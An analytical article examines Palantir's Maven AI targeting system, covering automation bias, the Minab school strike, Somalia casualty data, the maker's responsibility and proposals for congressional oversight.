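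### Whether Maven is a weapons system

Palantir officials say that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet is not the same as releasing a munition. General Christopher Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps while it was testing Maven, disagrees. When Manson asked him whether Maven was a weapons system, he answered, "Oh, absolutely," according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised her article for WIRED. He added, "Ultimately all this stuff will become automated," which is hard to reconcile with Sankar's assurance that there will always be a human on the loop.

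Emelia Probasco, a former Navy fire control officer who once had the authority to launch Tomahawk cruise missiles, also calls Maven a weapons system. She does not oppose the software, and she wrote the 2024 study that CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites for the comparison of 20 people with 2,000. She points out that operators of older automated weapons spent weeks in dedicated schools learning how the machines fail before they could operate them. According to Hvylya, Maven had no formal training programme after more than five years of use, although the Army began adding the software to its training in March 2026. In May 2026, Stanley put the number of users at over 50,000.

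Palantir's distinction is correct in that a pilot or a ship's crew still has to fire. But the missile goes to the coordinates that Maven sends, and the crew can rarely tell whether a building 1,000 kilometres away is a barracks. The person at the Maven screen is probably the last one who can tell. Calling Maven a weapons system would bring stricter testing and oversight, according to Hvylya, but the Pentagon could train its users properly whatever it calls the software.

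Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Although the participants were again members of the public, a short course that makes users comfortable with Maven without teaching them about its failures might be worse than no course.

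Training can also teach the wrong lesson. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew, after the system mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if this crew had waited.

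### When speed leaves room for judgment

CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". CSET similarly expects AI to preserve human judgment while speeding up ammunition resupply for artillery and the planning of daily air sorties, which now runs on a 72-hour cycle. It also expects new risks. These are projections, but the reasoning is sensible, because slow targeting was not necessarily careful. Drew Cukor estimated that only 3 percent of people's time went into analysis. An analyst who no longer has to collect printouts can spend that time checking whether a truck is really a launcher.

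Sankar's figures suggest that the saved hours went elsewhere. If Cukor's ratio applied to the old 4,000 hours of planning, 120 of them were analysis, or about seven minutes a strike. Software that removed only the data gathering would have cut the job to 120 hours, but Sankar says it now takes four. The two men were describing somewhat different work, so the comparison is loose, but a thirtyfold gap is too large for data gathering alone to explain. Either software now does most of the analysis too, or people do it at a stage Sankar didn't count.

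CSIS would be right only if commanders gave reviewers some of the time the software saves, instead of using all of it to strike more targets. Reviewers would also need to see the original images and at least one source that doesn't derive from the same detection, and be free to reject a target without justifying the delay. Ideally, they would record their own view of an object before seeing the software's label. Similarly, Sankar's 30 attempts at a plan improve human judgment only if a person compares the drafts and understands why one is better.

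To test whether fast approval still involves human judgment, the military could slip known false targets into the queue and count how many are approved. Airports already test screeners this way by projecting images of guns onto X-rays of harmless bags. A good catch rate would be much stronger evidence for Sankar's position than any figure about speed.

None of this helps much with a launcher that is about to fire, because there may be only a minute to decide. Strikes on most fixed buildings can wait longer. If one person spent ten minutes on each of Sankar's 1,000 strikes, the reviews would take 167 hours, or one working day for about 21 people. That is still a twenty-fourth of the time the planning used to take.

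## Civilian harm and who answers for it

Sankar says better technology also spares civilians, and if so, the speed of targeting would matter less. When Fox News asked him in his March 2026 interview about a strike that had killed more than 100 people at an Iranian school, he mostly deferred to the official investigation but said technology had a history of reducing collateral damage. He said that only 6 percent of bombs hit their targets in the Second World War, and that 50,000 French civilians died in "the prep fires for Normandy", the bombardment before the invasion.

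### Accuracy since 1944

Sankar's 6 percent figure is roughly fair. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's post-war study, estimated that about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, which is a generous definition of a hit. At the German oil plants it studied most closely, 87 of every 100 bombs missed the plant altogether, and only a few of the rest struck anything important. A strict enough definition would give a figure close to Sankar's.

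Sankar's figure of 50,000 French civilian deaths is about three times too high. The historian Antony Beevor estimates that the bombing before D-Day killed about 15,000 French civilians. Fifty thousand is closer to the toll of all Allied bombing of France during the war. The correction doesn't weaken Sankar's point much, since modern air forces can plainly hit a factory without flattening the town around it.

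But that is due to guided weapons, which came decades before Maven. Testing Sankar's claim would require comparing recent precision strikes planned with AI to recent ones planned without it, against similar targets and under similar rules.

A strike of the second kind went badly wrong in May 1999, when an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on a building in Belgrade that the CIA had identified as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the bombs killed three people. The embassy had moved a few years earlier, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still had its old address. Sankar could fairly use this case himself, because software that compared the databases with a current list of embassies might have prevented the mistake. The case also shows how little accuracy helps once someone has picked the wrong building, since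 the bombs went exactly where the crew sent them.

More recent strikes don't provide a clean baseline. In 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. But the American military has used Maven in Yemen too and rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so nobody outside the Pentagon can make the comparison that Sankar's claim requires.

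### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, and Iranian authorities have given figures ranging from 155 to more than 175.

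In March President Trump said he believed Iran had done it, because its munitions were "very inaccurate". The same month, an initial American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some staff had known within hours.

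The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who prepared the strike never saw the note.

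The military keeps a no-strike list of places it must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. A building catalogued as a Revolutionary Guard facility was presumably not on the list.

Bloomberg published the officials' account in September. As Torpey summarises it, they blamed bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the site into the software along with other candidates, and the software returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

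Few people were left to catch the error. Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on any such team reviewed the site before the launch. The Pentagon had set up its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to reduce civilian casualties, but the center went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites officials as saying that the nine may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Trump administration made those cuts, which would have been dangerous even if the military had used different targeting software or none at all.

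Central Command has since begun reviewing and refreshing planned targets more thoroughly before a strike and using more publicly available information about civilian activity, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting. It also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the software.

The official findings were still secret in late September. Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon's spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March what part Maven played and had received no public answer. A UN fact-finding mission went further than any American inquiry is known to have gone, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching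 an indiscriminate attack, having failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target.

### Human error and reliance on software

In March, Sankar speculated that the investigation would show that more sophisticated technology "would prevent collateral damage". In an October interview, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he called Bloomberg's report "inaccurate", said "the likely cause is human error", and added that Palantir had built AI agents that check information.

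If Sankar meant in his March prediction that Maven had made such a strike less likely, the officials' account contradicts him. If he meant that better software could have prevented the strike, he is probably right, because a program that searched the web for the building might have found the school's own site in seconds. But Maven was in use that day, and no such check prevented the strike.

A human error can also be a case of over-reliance on software. Suppose an analyst sees that the record for a building is ten years old, assumes Maven would have warned her if anything had changed, and moves on to the next target. Her mistake is relying on the software. An accident investigator would want to know whether she got that assumption from her training, something on the screen, or a salesman.

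The two explanations are compatible if the software made a difference. It could be argued that it made none, since people failed to update the database years before Maven's users saw the entry, and planners working from paper could have hit the same school, much as the CIA's planners hit the embassy. However, a wrong record leads to deaths only if every later check misses it, and the officials Bloomberg cited say one of those checks was missing partly because users thought the software was doing it.

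A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new features check for anything that would disqualify a target, and that they have already caught some anomalies. That is an improvement and supports Sankar's general view of technology, though it doesn't prove that the old version was defective. But users now have better reason to leave the checking to Maven, and automation bias could make any problems the agents miss more dangerous. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so the same school could presumably come up as a target again unless a person fixes the entry.

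### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a test of Sankar's claim comes from Somalia, where the US has bombed the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab for well over a decade. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, compared the two years before Project Maven's image-recognition models arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after.

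Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from an increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect strikes that were deadlier on average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to about 32 in 153, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

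The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. These changes could explain the whole increase. They also make the "before" period a poor baseline, because the looser rules were in force for its last nine months. The bombing was already heavy before Maven could have had much effect. Africa Command, the headquarters responsible for Somalia, counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

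The casualty counts are disputed too. Airwars combines news reports, military statements, Amnesty's research, released government documents and Somali social media, according to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023). Africa Command said al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced people into making false claims. But its own record is hard to believe. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the command still admitted to only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, from more than a decade of attacks. By then Amnesty had investigated just five strikes and found 14 deaths.

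A before-and-after comparison can show that civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but not why they rose or whether they would have risen further without it. Shabibi is fairly careful about this, concluding that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm and that working out its role is close to impossible while the Pentagon hides which strikes used it. A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules. The Pentagon could probably do that from its own records.

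The evidence from Somalia is also only indirect evidence about Sankar's product, because the models used there were an early form of Project Maven from before Palantir joined. According to Katrina Manson, the first generation detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain.

A better detector would not necessarily have helped in Barisha, a Syrian village near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, which American forces raided in 2019. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and that detection put the men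 in danger.

### The maker's share of responsibility

Sankar told Douthat that Palantir's customers are "responsible" for what they do with its software, and that the company picks its partners carefully. Palantir would have little moral reason to take that care if its customers' responsibility fully excused the maker. His position makes better sense as a claim that Palantir is responsible for whom it supplies and the customer is responsible for each strike.

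Palantir divided responsibility in much the same way after Minab. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. The laws of war also require those who plan and order an attack to verify the target, a duty they cannot transfer to a contractor.

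Critics reply that a software maker affects the decision to strike long before anyone gives the order. Someone at Palantir or the Pentagon decided whether a user would see the age of a record beside the recommendation, and whether a ten-year-old record would block a target or pass without a warning. A commander may not know that anyone made these engineering choices. The Brennan Center argues that proprietary software makes it hard for the military to inspect targeting algorithms for biases that could lead it to misidentify civilians. In 2025 the Army warned that a battlefield communications system by Palantir and Anduril was a "black box" and that it could not verify users' access. That problem didn't concern targeting, and the Army has apparently dealt with it, but it shows that the military doesn't always understand the software it buys.

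This criticism blames Palantir without excusing the military. A commander can be fully responsible for ordering a strike on a school while an engineer is responsible for a screen that hid the age of the data. Sankar partly accepts this when he says that the technology industry can't "abdicate" the job of designing safe products. According to Small Wars Journal, he also told Bloomberg TV in March that people would remember Iran as the first large operation "really driven" by AI. A company that takes some of the credit for an operation almost certainly had some part in its failures. The new agents also make Palantir's position harder to defend, because they are meant to find deficiencies in intelligence.

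American law may still protect the company. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court largely shielded contractors from lawsuits over design defects in military equipment if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is less clear how that would apply to software that changes constantly.

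Palantir's most controversial partnership is with the Israeli defence ministry, announced in January 2024. In a 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, the special rapporteur Francesca Albanese, an independent expert, accused dozens of companies of profiting from Israel's conduct. She found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir had supplied predictive policing technology and its AI platform, which combines battlefield data for automated decision-making. She cited public remarks by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and a board meeting in Tel Aviv as signs that Palantir's leaders knew of the unlawful use of force and failed to withdraw. Amnesty later named Palantir among 15 companies it accused of contributing to Israel's crimes.

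Palantir has replied that it is proud to support Israel's defence but had no part in Lavender or Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, and that both predate the partnership. This answers one accusation but leaves open what its software has done in Gaza. Albanese did not trace a particular strike to Palantir, and "reasonable grounds" is well short of proof. Human Rights Watch has criticised the Israeli military's digital tools for relying on incomplete data and inexact estimates, but that finding is not about Palantir's tools. Still, Palantir can't easily say that the customer alone is responsible, because by Sankar's account it chose this customer with care.

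### What Congress could ask for

In November 2026 Just Security published *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), a list of questions for Congress to put to Pentagon officials about how the department uses AI for targeting and what protects civilians from harm. The Brennan Center wants the Pentagon to disclose its spending on AI and the known risks and failures of the systems it buys. It also wants Congress to require testing of those systems before and during their use.

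Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), proposes a stronger rule, under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. The military would also have to explain the system's role publicly. Commanders would object to losing Maven in the middle of a war, with some reason, because going back to slower and more scattered information could also get civilians killed. A suspension limited to pre-planned strikes on fixed buildings would hamper them much less. The House's draft defence bill contains no stop rule, but it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommends attacks, a description that fits Maven well.

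Three facts would settle much of the argument about Minab: the date on the record that Maven's users saw, whether anyone opened a recent image, and what the users had been taught the software would check. To judge Sankar's broader claim, Congress would need to know how many strikes were planned with Maven and how many without it, and how many civilians died in each group.

Palantir has begun to talk more about these matters. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company focusing on civilian protection in anticipation of difficulties in a divided Washington. Palantir has also hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as Democrats prepare to scrutinise it, according to a Hoodline headline reposted by EPIC, a privacy group. In reply to Airwars and The Intercept, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The company may have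 commercial reasons for saying so and still be right, but it would be more convincing if it asked the Pentagon to release the strike records.
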